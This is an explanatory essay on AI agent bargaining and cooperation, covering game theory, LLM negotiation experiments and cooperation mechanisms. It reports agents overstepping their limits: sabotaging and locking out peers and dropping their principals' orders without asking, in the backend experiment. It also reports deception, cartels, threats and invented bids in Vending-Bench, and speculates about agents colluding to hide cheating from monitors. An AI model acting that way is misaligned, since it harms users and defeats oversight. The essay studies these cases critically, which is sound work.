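The problem arises when the parties' positions differ. In Torges's concert example, suppose the two people get 3 and 2 from Bach, 2 and 3 from Stravinsky, and nothing if they go to different concerts. Tossing a fair coin gives both the same expected payoff without lowering their combined payoff, so every impartial rule selects it. If the payoffs are instead 4 and 1 for Bach and 2 and 2 for Stravinsky, three reasonable rules select different plans. Maximizing the total payoff selects Bach, and maximizing the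 payoff of whoever does worst selects Stravinsky. Maximizing the product of the expected payoffs selects the coin toss, which gives 3 and 1.5.

Stastny and colleagues propose agents that can follow more than one rule. If agent 1 accepts either equal gains or the Nash solution, and agent 2 accepts either the largest total or the Nash solution, they can settle on five hours each. In experiments with small learning programs, this flexibility significantly increased cooperation, but it can also make an agent easier to exploit. If agent 1 also accepts the largest total, agent 2 can insist on it and push agent 1 down to two hours. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off between flexibility and protection from exploitation as fundamental.

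### Patience and private information

Nash's rule specifies an outcome but not the negotiation that leads to it. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a negotiation in which the parties take turns making offers. One proposes a split. The other either accepts it or waits a round and makes a counteroffer, but a deal is worth less the later it comes.

Suppose the two agents are arguing over the six spare hours. With each round of delay, the hours keep a fraction *δ*₁ of their value to agent 1 and *δ*₂ of their value to agent 2. Let *M* be the share agent 1 gets when it makes the offer, and *N* the share agent 2 gets when it does. Agent 1 only has to offer agent 2 as much as waiting is worth to it, so 1 − *M* = *δ*₂*N*. By the same reasoning, 1 − *N* = *δ*₁*M*. Together these give

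*M* = (1 − *δ*₂) / (1 − *δ*₁*δ*₂)

If a deal keeps 90% of its value for agent 1 and 80% for agent 2 after each round of delay, agent 1 gets about 71% of the spare hours by offering first. If the two swap their levels of patience, agent 1 gets about 36%. An agent with a distant deadline and low running costs can therefore get a larger share than an equally clever one whose principal needs an answer in ten minutes. When both are very patient, the advantage of going first almost disappears. At 99% each, agent 1 gets 50.3% of the spare hours, which is nearly the Nash solution.

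In this model the first offer is always accepted, because each side knows exactly how patient the other is. Real negotiators usually have to guess. A seller may be willing to take $40 for a bicycle that a buyer would pay $50 for, but if the seller claims to need $55 and the buyer claims to have only $35, they may never trade. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, when neither side can be sure beforehand that a worthwhile trade exists, no set of rules can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens while also giving both sides a reason to be honest, leaving them free to walk away and needing no outside subsidy. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites this theorem as context for its finding that even the strongest agents missed some of the possible gains from trade. More intelligence alone doesn't remove the obstacle, because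 each side still has a reason to hide the price it would accept.

### Bargaining without talking

Language models can sometimes divide things sensibly without exchanging any offers. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* with a game called the Bargaining Table. Two players have positions on a nine-by-nine board scattered with disks of different values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disk to itself or to the other player. If both assign a disk to the same player, that player receives its value. Otherwise, each loses 20% of that value.

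The researchers had two open models from OpenAI, GPT-oss-20B and the larger GPT-oss-120B, play one side against recorded choices from an earlier study of 93 university students. Of the simple strategies they compared, a cooperative one that gives each disk to the nearer player was closest to the models' play.

With plain instructions, the smaller model averaged 28.5 points and its human partner 18.8. The larger model also averaged 28.5, but its partner got 32.0, so almost all the benefit of the larger model went to the human. Telling the models to be greedy lowered both of their own scores, to about 25 for the smaller one and 27 for the larger. More reasoning didn't reliably raise the players' combined score, which averaged 53.1 across the two models with low reasoning effort, 55.1 with medium and 53.6 with high.

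These results show that the models often avoid damaging disputes when the board makes one split obvious, but not that they can bargain, because the students' choices could not change in response to the models. Most negotiations also lack a cue as clear as which player is nearer.

### Offers that could not pass

Models do worse when the deal everyone could accept isn't the one that looks best to the agent making the offer. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had the open model Qwen3-Next-80B play three representatives, each told to do as well as it could for its group. One asked for a particular plan, a second chose one plan to propose, and all three voted on it. A single "no" left every group with its fallback payoff. The payoffs in one game were as follows.

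| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The proposer offered the plan that would give it 77. The requesting party, which would have dropped from 42 to 33, voted no. The proposer got 41, but it could have had 51 by granting the request or 57 by offering the other compromise.

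This mistake was common. In all 60 games of the final experiment, the party at risk asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, so granting every request would have put such a plan to the vote each time. The proposer offered one in only 6 games, even with a reminder that it needed three votes. When Ali gave another copy of the proposer the same information plus a count of how many groups would gain from each plan, it offered one in 31 games. That was a large improvement, but picking at random would have done about as well, because two of the four plans in each game helped everyone.

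Across both versions, the voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the threatened party rejected all 83 that would have harmed it. The model could tell a good offer from a bad one when voting, but it often failed to consider how the voters would respond when it made an offer.

Requiring fewer votes is an easy way to get more deals, but it changes the kind of deals reached. In an earlier experiment, Ali had GPT-4.1 play 12 games with conflicting interests, each in two versions. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and every one left one group worse off than its fallback. Under unanimity, only 2 passed, and both helped everyone. A veto protected each party from the other two, but with a short-sighted proposer it usually led to no deal.

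### Agents that trade for people

Trade is an easier kind of bargaining, because money can be divided into small amounts and a disappointed buyer can try another seller. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested it with real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting anyone.

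Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and only one led to actual exchanges. In that version, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants generally rated individual deals as fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

In two of the other versions, each participant had an equal chance of getting an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, or on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. Anthropic also compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

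The participants mostly didn't notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. This makes sense given the disagreement point, since a seller who would otherwise have kept an unwanted bicycle is better off with $38 and can't see that another agent would have got $65.

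Instructions affected the outcomes less than the model did. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so the test is weak evidence about markets where people try to cheat or manipulate one another's agents.

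If better models win better terms, people have a reason to choose their agents strategically. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat this choice as a game. They used average results from earlier alternating-offer negotiations among 13 models, and asked which model each of two people would choose, given the other's choice. In the game's only equilibrium, one person chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a platform limited both people to a selection of Google's Gemini models, their combined payoff at equilibrium rose by about 11%. It rose by about 30% if the platform instead recommended pairs of models and gave people vouchers when both followed the recommendation.

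Those models are now old, and the 11% gain depends on leaving out one Gemini model that would otherwise create a worse equilibrium. Regardless of the figures, two people can each choose the best available negotiator against the other's and still end up with less value to share.

### Predicting how people bargain

Many agents will bargain with people as well as with other agents, and the training that makes a model helpful may make it worse at predicting what people will do. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of open models. Each pair had a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a version of it trained further on examples and human preferences. They call the second version "aligned", using the word more broadly than to mean that a model serves its principal.

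The models predicted about 10,000 decisions that people had made in games with several rounds. In the bargaining game, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum of money that lost value each round, much as in Rubinstein's analysis. The base model's predicted probabilities matched people's decisions more closely in 213 of 235 valid comparisons across all the games, and in 75 of 79 for bargaining.

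In the first round of bargaining, however, aligned models predicted choices better than base models, winning 61 comparisons to 32. From the second round onwards, base models won 82 comparisons to 4. Aligned models also predicted choices better in games played only once, by 57 comparisons to 14.

Shapira and colleagues attribute this to what the further training rewards. Human raters tend to approve of fair, cooperative answers, so aligned models lean towards how people ought to behave. That is a reasonable guide to what two players will do before they have any history with each other. But people may retaliate after an insulting offer, or refuse a deal that would still benefit them, and the base models captured more of this behaviour.

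The experiment measured prediction, so it doesn't show that base models would negotiate better deals. The human players were also facing language models, although those in the bargaining game hadn't been told this. When developers test negotiating agents against people simulated by an aligned model, the agents may face opponents who are more reasonable than real people.

### Three agents and one backend

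Most of these tests begin with a known set of options and parties who know they are bargaining. Anthropic's August 2026 experiments on groups of Claude agents had neither. In each run, three copies of the same model were told to rewrite the same Python backend, the server side of an online service, but one had to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript. Each worked from its own virtual machine, a simulated computer, while the backend ran on a fourth. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic observed each run for four hours and did 120 runs with each model.

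With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another by shutting down programs and cutting off access, and they disguised their own software to keep the others from removing it.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. In a settlement by force, one agent locked the others out. In a settlement by passivity, all but one agent refused to continue. A truce required all three agents to agree on a resolution, such as standing down. The remaining runs never settled.

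With Mythos 5, the most capable model in the experiment, about 118 of 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

The 98% figure covers only how the runs ended, so it makes the agents' behaviour sound more peaceful than it was. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then restored the others' access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that greater ability doesn't necessarily make models better at coordinating, because it also lets them use force sooner. In one run, a Mythos Preview agent noted that cutting off the others could harm real colleagues, but weighed this against an endless struggle that would leave the service unusable. In bargaining terms, that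 struggle was the disagreement point, and it was bad enough to make force look reasonable.

Many truces began when an agent realised that the others were following contradictory orders and were not hostile. The agents left written apologies, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene. Anthropic suspects that success depends partly on whether a model considers what the others want and how they will react. Ali's proposers failed at a simpler version of this reasoning when they made offers that another party was certain to reject.

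In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter themselves by agreeing to compare how well the application performed in each language and let the winner keep the backend. A single backend could not be divided like server hours, so a contest was a sensible replacement for a fight, much like Clifton's simulated war over a territory.

But the choice of what to measure strongly influences who wins. In the run that Anthropic describes, the Rust agent expected Rust to win a performance test, and called its own proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that would favour Rust but seem neutral to the other agents, and reminded itself not to look as if it was choosing metrics to suit itself. Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and abandoned their orders.

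Torges predicted that negotiating over a standard of fairness would reproduce the original dispute, since each standard favours somebody. The Rust agent did treat the choice of standard as something to win, but the agents still reached an agreement, possibly because all three were copies of one model and probably had similar ideas about what makes a contest fair. So the experiment gives little reason to expect the same from agents built by rival companies. It is also unclear whether Mythos 5 reached so many truces because it is more capable or because its training encouraged cooperation.

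### Whom does a truce serve?

The commentary *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that the performance contest produced a truce among the agents but failed the users. The agents agreed to drop the orders of two of the three users, and nobody asked those two users first.

The backend could end up in only one language, so at least two users were bound to be disappointed. The main objection is that the agents decided which two. If the agents instead call a truce and refer the question to a person, the users lose a few hours but make the decision themselves. They might discover that they work for the same company and had failed to talk to each other. One might care a great deal about the language while another would happily change, or they might decide to keep three separate copies of the program.

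An agent's order to use Go doesn't include a second choice or any measure of how much its principal would lose by giving way. In the server example, both agents could work out whether five hours was better than no deal. The agents in the contest had no such payoffs to compare, so they could not know whether they were making a good bargain for anyone. They were also bargaining with something their principals had not authorised them to give up. For similar reasons, a lawyer usually needs the client's approval before settling.

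The commentary recommends rules that the agents cannot renegotiate. When orders conflict, the system should stop and return the decision to people. Agents should not have administrator rights that let them lock one another out, and someone other than the agents should judge whether a task is complete. These ordinary constraints would also improve the bargaining. If no agent can take control of the backend, the disagreement point becomes a pause instead of a fight, and each agent has less reason to act against the others first.

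It is uncertain how often such rules would matter in practice. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, but the researchers gave the agents contradictory orders and extensive control over the machines. The 98% should not be read as an estimate of what would happen elsewhere, a caution given in the commentary. Anderson expects the problem to grow if training makes agents more persistent, because small mistakes in their instructions could then cause conflict even where everyone is supposed to cooperate.

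Making agents quicker to give way would not solve this. If an agent abandons its orders whenever another agent proposes a reasonable-sounding contest, a rival company can propose contests it expects to win. Stastny and colleagues found the same trade-off between agreeing easily and being easy to exploit, but here the loss falls on a principal who may never learn that a negotiation took place.

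## Can models be trained to negotiate and cooperate?

The agents in the previous section negotiated using habits they had picked up in general training. Developers can also train a model specifically to negotiate, by having it practise on disputes and rewarding good results. They must decide what counts as a good result, and a poor choice can teach the model to agree too easily or to cheat.

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, to resolve conflicts between values. Training took about 110 hours on a single GPU.

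### Practice against a copy

The researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write 1,100 dilemmas. Some are grave, such as which of two patients should get a hospital's last ventilator, and others are everyday, such as what to do about a coworker who takes credit for shared ideas. Gemini also wrote 25 pairs of opposed personas, which are short instructions about what an agent should prioritize. In one pair, one agent prioritizes the cheapest option and the other prioritizes the best quality.

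In each practice conversation, two agents receive the same dilemma and opposite personas. One agent is the model in training, and the other is a frozen copy of it. The copy doesn't learn from the conversation, but the researchers update it to match the model as training goes on. This way the opponent improves along with the model, and the researchers don't have to build a separate one.

The agents talk for up to seven turns, and both speak in each turn. After every turn, a second model, GPT-4o-mini, judges whether they have explicitly agreed on the same concrete plan. Agreeing on vague principles doesn't count, and neither does giving in unwillingly. Once the agents agree, the model in training writes up the plan, and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5. If seven turns pass without agreement, the score is 0.

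The score measures how well the plan serves Collective Agency, an objective some of the same researchers had proposed earlier. Collective Agency means the continual growth of people's and agents' capacity to act. Its four aspects are knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality (the ability to adapt and endure).

The model holds eight conversations about each dilemma with the same pair of personas, and the training compares them with one another. If *rᵢ* is the score of conversation *i*, its advantage is

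*Âᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean(*r*)) / (std(*r*) + *ε*)

where std(*r*) is the standard deviation of the scores and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Take a group of four for simplicity, with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 0. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.87, so the advantages are about 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60. Training then makes what was said in the first two conversations more likely and what was said in the failed one less likely. The conversation that scored 3 has no effect.

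The same score can have a different effect in another group. With scores of 5, 5, 5 and 3, the advantage of the 3 is −1.73, so training discourages that modest agreement slightly more strongly than it discouraged the complete failure in the first group. If all the conversations in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, which happened with about a quarter of the training conversations.

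The score depends on the written plan, but the updates apply only to the dialogue that led to it. Anantaprayoon and colleagues wanted to improve negotiation and considered writing a summary the easier skill. However, every remark in a conversation gets the same credit, so an empty compliment is rewarded as much as a useful concession.

### Better agreements, according to AI judges

During training, the share of test negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of turns needed fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. The lowest score in each group rose from about 1.6 to 3.9, while the highest reached about 5 by the middle of training. The model mainly learned to avoid bad negotiations, since its best ones were already close to the maximum.

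The researchers then compared the trained model with the original (base) model and with a "single-agent" version, which had learned the same objective by working alone on open-ended questions, such as how to plan a family holiday. GPT-5.2 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and a win counted only if it preferred the same answer both times. The models wrote answers by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word, or by sampling, which picks at random among likely words.

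| Comparison | Judged on | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation-trained against base | Resolving conflicts | 57.1% | 63.0% |
| Negotiation-trained against single-agent | Resolving conflicts | 67.7% | 72.8% |
| Single-agent against base | Resolving conflicts | 39.8% | 41.8% |
| Negotiation-trained against single-agent | Collective Agency, open-ended questions | 38.4% | 40.4% |

The percentages are win rates for the model named first. The 57.1% is weak evidence of improvement because the standard deviation across the three runs was nearly ten points. The 63.0% is stronger evidence, with a standard deviation of under three points. Scores on general tests of instruction-following, mathematics and science barely changed.

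The third row is perhaps the most interesting part of the case for coordination. A model trained alone on the objective was worse at resolving conflicts than one without that training. Anantaprayoon and colleagues found that this model often proposed plans that fitted the objective but were impractical. A model trained to negotiate avoided this problem, but the last row shows that it did worse than the single-agent version on ordinary open-ended questions, which the single-agent version had practised.

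It is unclear how much of the improvement came from negotiating. The single-agent version practised on different questions, scored its own answers and used different technical settings. The researchers did not run a fairer comparison with a model that answered the same 1,100 dilemmas alone. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the dialogue from the effects of the dilemmas, the personas or the training method.

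Faster agreement isn't evidence of better negotiating either. Under greedy decoding, the single-agent version needed 1.73 turns to agree, compared with 2.13 for the base model, yet GPT-5.2 usually chose the base model's answers. Anantaprayoon and colleagues warn that quick agreement may mean premature compromise.

No people judged the results, and the AI judges often disagreed. When GPT-5.2 rescored 100 negotiations that GPT-4o-mini had scored, the two gave the same score only 28% of the time, and their scores had a correlation of 0.24. The researchers reply that training depends only on the order of the scores, and that GPT-5.2's average did rise with GPT-4o-mini's score. But GPT-5.2's average was 3.22 for plans that GPT-4o-mini scored at 3 and only 3.58 for plans it scored at 5. With a difference this small, the two judges must often rank a given pair of conversations differently, and training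 relies on such comparisons.

The model also negotiated with only one copy of itself at a time, so the experiment can't show how it would deal with a person, a rival company's model, or a group in which two parties might join forces against a third.

### A score that favours agreement

One test dilemma concerns a therapist whose client confesses to a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. One agent's persona protects confidentiality, and the other's pursues justice. The negotiation-trained model proposed encouraging the client to come forward voluntarily, and said this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated". The base model proposed an anonymous disclosure through a legal intermediary. GPT-5.2 preferred the first answer and criticised the second partly for overpromising that the prisoner would go free, although the first made the same promise. Neither model addressed the hard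 part of the dilemma, which is what the therapist should do if the client refuses.

The scoring instructions encourage this kind of answer by telling the judge to reward "synthesis", in which everyone wins more, over compromise, in which everyone loses a little. A plan that relies on implicit trade-offs typically scores 3, and one that frames the problem as zero-sum scores 1. But some conflicts are about dividing something fixed, like the ten hours on the server, and an honest answer has to make that clear. A model trained on these scores may learn to present such trade-offs as wins for both sides.

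Giving zero for failure is also a problem because it sets the disagreement point at the bottom of the scale, so almost any deal is better than none. Real negotiators sometimes ought to walk away, as the threatened parties in Ali's voting games did when they rejected every offer that would have harmed them. Some of the personas also have aims that nobody should accommodate. For example, one agent is instructed to steer the outcome stealthily towards a secret third party, yet an agent negotiating with it can earn a positive score only by reaching an agreement. The rule against unwilling surrender offers some protection, but it doesn't penalize an agent that gives in willingly.

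Power is the most questionable of the four aspects. The instructions define it as the capacity to carry out one's intentions and describe power without benevolence as tyranny. In the therapist's dilemma, it means little more than having a workable plan. But Hendrycks and Mazeika list aversion to power as an area of safety research, because an AI system with more power is harder to correct. If developers used Collective Agency to train agents that control money or computer systems, the score could reward gaining influence whenever a judge model rated it as benevolent. Anantaprayoon and colleagues say that such systems should support decisions, with people responsible for the final choice.

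### When a group agrees on the wrong answer

Agreement is an even poorer measure of success when the question has a correct answer. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025) tested how one agent's training method affects a group's conclusions. The agent joins a discussion without giving answers. When members hold contradictory beliefs, it tries to make them slow down and re-examine their reasons. The researchers call this friction.

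In one task, a well-known card puzzle, the group saw four cards, such as D, A, 4 and 7, and had to choose which to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose 4, which can't break it. In the other task, the group used a balance scale to work out the weights of five coloured blocks.

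The researchers trained the small open model Llama 3 8B in six ways. Four of them show the main differences:

- **Imitation** trains the model to copy good interventions.
- **PPO** is a standard form of training on feedback, with a second model scoring the interventions.
- **DPO** skips the second model. It takes pairs of interventions and directly makes the better one more likely.
- **FAAF**, the researchers' own earlier method, also compares pairs, but does so both with and without a description of the group's disagreement. The aim is to teach the model which disagreements matter.

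Each trained agent then joined 50 simulated discussions per task, with copies of GPT-4o-mini as the other members.

| Training | Groups with the right cards | Statements agreed about the blocks | Share of those that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 35.5% | 4.3 | 12.4% |
| PPO | 40.9% | 3.8 | 7.0% |
| DPO | 41.8% | 5.7 | 16.6% |
| FAAF | 48.5% | 5.1 | 7.1% |

Groups with the DPO agent agreed on the most statements about the blocks, so an evaluation that counted only agreements would have ranked that agent first. But about one in six of those statements was wrong. Groups with the FAAF agent agreed on slightly fewer statements and made less than half as many errors.

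Nath and colleagues give a mathematical reason why ordinary training may not suit group work. It assumes that whatever the agent does takes effect directly. In a discussion, the other members interpret a remark before acting on it, so the probability that the group takes action *a* in situation *s* is

*P*(*a* | *s*) = Σₐ′ *π*ᴵ(*a*′ | *s*) *π*ᶜ(*a* | *s*, *a*′)

Here *π*ᴵ is the probability that the agent makes remark *a*′, and *π*ᶜ is the probability that the others turn that remark into action *a*. For example, if the agent advises turning over an odd card but doesn't mention the even one, the group may turn over A, 7 and 4, which is wrong because the 4 is unnecessary. The researchers prove that DPO and similar methods are guaranteed to find the best behaviour only if nobody changes the agent's actions in this way.

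To test this, they told the simulated members to acknowledge the agent's remarks but not to act on them. The results only partly fit the theory. Groups with the imitation agent got worse at the card puzzle, falling from 35.5% to 28.3%. With DPO, the share of correct solutions rose slightly to 42.8%, although a score that gives partial credit fell. In the block task, the error rate with DPO halved to 8.4%. FAAF still did best on the card puzzle, at 52.6%, and its groups agreed on far more about the blocks than before. The researchers suggest that the members kept restating and refining the same claims, and the evaluation counted these repetitions as shared beliefs.

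The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that training methods change group results than for the proposed explanation. All the group members were language models, and FAAF was designed for this kind of intervention. Still, the results suggest that a useful team member sometimes has to delay agreement, which training on quick settlements would discourage.

### Training for teamwork

AI companies have so far disclosed only one kind of training for agents in groups, in which a lead agent assigns tasks to subagents. Anderson expects companies to try more complex kinds as they prepare agents for larger tasks, and describes how each could go wrong.

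In fully cooperative training, all the agents share a goal and are rewarded for reaching it. A subagent that does whatever the lead agent assigns will usually do well, so it may learn to follow other agents in general, including those with no authority over it. OpenAI believes such training was an important reason its agents deferred to one another in their attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Anderson notes that Claude agents have also coordinated without permission, and thinks it would help to know whether subagent training explains that too. If it does, developers could change the training. It would be more worrying if models had learned to coordinate as a general strategy for earning rewards.

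Cooperative training can also make agents harder to monitor. Agents with a limited number of words or turns do better with short messages, which may drift into a shorthand that people can't follow.

Developers could instead reward each agent for its own contribution. Suppose helping a teammate improves the team's result by 4 points but lowers the helper's measured contribution by 1. An agent rewarded for its measured contribution learns not to help, whereas it would learn to help if rewarded for the team's result. Agents might also exaggerate what they did or leave the hard work to others. In Anderson's example, agents on a research project can all see each other's changes to shared code, and an agent could protect its credit by disguising its changes so that the others can't use them. This is a prediction about future training, and Anderson has no experiment to support it.

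Competitive training rewards an agent for beating others or making money. The agent can learn to exploit weaker agents, and training it to resist exploitation may make it hold on to its current goal so firmly that people find the agent harder to correct. Anderson gives an example of this kind of training, a simulated vending-machine business run by Claude.

### Claude's vending machines

Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending-machine business to run for a year. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and manage stock, and its score is its final bank balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location. The web page *Andon Labs* describes an Arena test of Claude Mythos Preview in which the instructions included a threat to shut down agents that performed badly.

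Anderson writes that Claude began lying, forming illegal cartels, threatening rivals and refusing refunds in the Arena after Anthropic trained it to resist adversarial agents. Anderson says these behaviours "disappeared" once Anthropic removed this training and some business training from Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, the safety report published with the model, confirms that the previous model, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents. According to the card, this training "inadvertently contributed" to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, and Anthropic removed it. But the card discusses this in connection with Vending-Bench 2, where a single model runs the business, and not in connection with the Arena.

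Other evidence shows that the behaviour neither began with Opus 4.7 nor disappeared entirely in Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), a summary of an earlier safety report, lists price collusion, deception and false claims among Opus 4.6's problems. The Opus 4.8 card mentions Opus 4.7's training only as an example, so earlier models may or may not have had similar training. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models did. The testers found no cases of the deception or power-seeking they had seen before.

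Anthropic also reports that, after this change, Opus 4.8 was easier to scam and worse at negotiating good deals with other agents. At the highest effort setting, it finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. At the lower "High" setting, the gap was much smaller, with Opus 4.8 finishing with $5,787 and Opus 4.7 with $7,971. Other parts of the models' training may also have differed, so these figures don't measure the effect of the removed training alone. But they fit the trade-off that Stastny and colleagues found between flexibility and protection from exploitation.

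Later models returned to the old behaviour. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5, released in June, as a step back towards the earlier models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the model as the company's most aligned yet on an automated behavioural audit, but the card has no section on Vending-Bench. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Opus 5 had set a record on the test while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refund requests. A model can evidently do well on a broad audit and still cheat when competing for money, at least in a simulation.

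Vending Times (2026) reports a contest between Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi. Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, and broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. These counts are an imperfect measure of harm because the models had been coordinating their prices, and a seller that breaks a price-fixing deal deceives its partners but may help its customers.

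Developers could have another language model watch for cheating and penalise it during training. Anderson argues that this won't be enough while cheating still brings high rewards, because models will be under pressure to cheat more subtly or to collude in hiding it from the monitor. Anthropic instead removed the training that had contributed to the problem, which also made the model somewhat worse at bargaining. The company says it is now working on training that improves business ability while keeping the model honest.

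Developers may not have to solve this through training alone. Opus 4.8 did worse partly because scammers could cheat it. A market with enforceable contracts or reliable records of past conduct would give scammers fewer chances, so an honest agent would need less training in how to defend itself.

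## Which mechanisms make cooperation pay for self-interested agents?

An agent that cares only about its principal's interests will cooperate if cooperating gives its principal a higher payoff. In a social dilemma, cooperating doesn't do this, but additions to the game can change that. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such additions cooperation mechanisms and compare four: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. All four keep the agents' original options available and add no value from outside the game.

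The shared server from the first section can illustrate each mechanism. Two agents each get a payoff of 2 if both keep their load moderate and 1 if both flood the server. If only one floods it, that agent gets 3 and the other gets 0.

### Repetition

Suppose that after every round there is a probability *δ* that the same two agents will share the server again. Each follows a grim-trigger strategy, which means cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting in every later round. If agent A keeps cooperating, its expected total is

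2 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + … = 2/(1 − *δ*)

If A defects now, it gets 3 once and 1 in each later round:

3 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2 ≥ 3(1 − *δ*) + *δ*, which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1/2. With an 80% chance of another round, A expects 10 from cooperating and 7 from defecting. With a 30% chance, it expects about 2.9 from cooperating and 3.4 from defecting, so it defects.

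The agents must not know which round is the last. If they did, both would defect in it, since nobody could punish them afterwards. They would then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the start.

Grim trigger is also unforgiving. If each agent defects by mistake in 1% of rounds, about a third of partnerships will break down within 20 rounds. Tit-for-tat, which did very well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move, so it cooperates again once its partner does. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 acted more like grim trigger in one set of experiments, defecting permanently after a single defection by its partner, even if the partner cooperated from then on.

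### Reputation

Many agents will deal with a given partner only once. An agent that defects can still lose the cooperation of later partners if they can see how it behaved. The payoff calculation is the same as for repeated interaction with one partner if every later partner sees the defection and responds to it.

Interpreting the record is the hard part. Suppose agent C has cheated others, and agent A defects against C as a punishment. If agent D then meets A and sees only that A defected, A looks like a cheat, and D may punish A for punishing C. If D can also see C's history, it can follow a better rule, under which an agent loses its good standing only by defecting against a partner in good standing. But to apply this rule, D needs the records of A's past partners and of their partners.

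### Mediation

Besides cooperating or defecting, each agent can delegate to the mediator described earlier. The mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. The table gives A's payoff for every combination.

| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **A defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

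A risks nothing by delegating, but this depends on how the mediator treats an agent that delegates alone. If the mediator cooperated on behalf of anyone who delegated, A could defect against a delegating B and get 3, leaving B with 0, so mutual delegation would no longer be an equilibrium.

### Contracts

Suppose both agents sign a contract under which a defector pays the other agent 1.5. A lone defector then ends up with 1.5 instead of 3, and its partner gets 1.5 instead of 0. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

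| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns A 0.5 more whatever B does, so it is the dominant action for both. As with the fine in the first section, any payment above 1 works, but here the money compensates the agent that lost out. If both cooperate, neither pays anything. Madmon and Tennenholtz use the same feature when they discuss how a mediator can steer people's choices by promising payments it never has to make.

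### Cooperation becomes possible, not certain

Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem that covers all four mechanisms. It applies to any game with a Nash equilibrium *s*\* and another outcome *a* that every player prefers to it. With mediation or contracts, the players can get their payoffs from *a* in a subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies where nobody gains by deviating at any point in the game, even after someone else has deviated. Repetition and reputation with full histories give the same result if the chance of another round is high enough.

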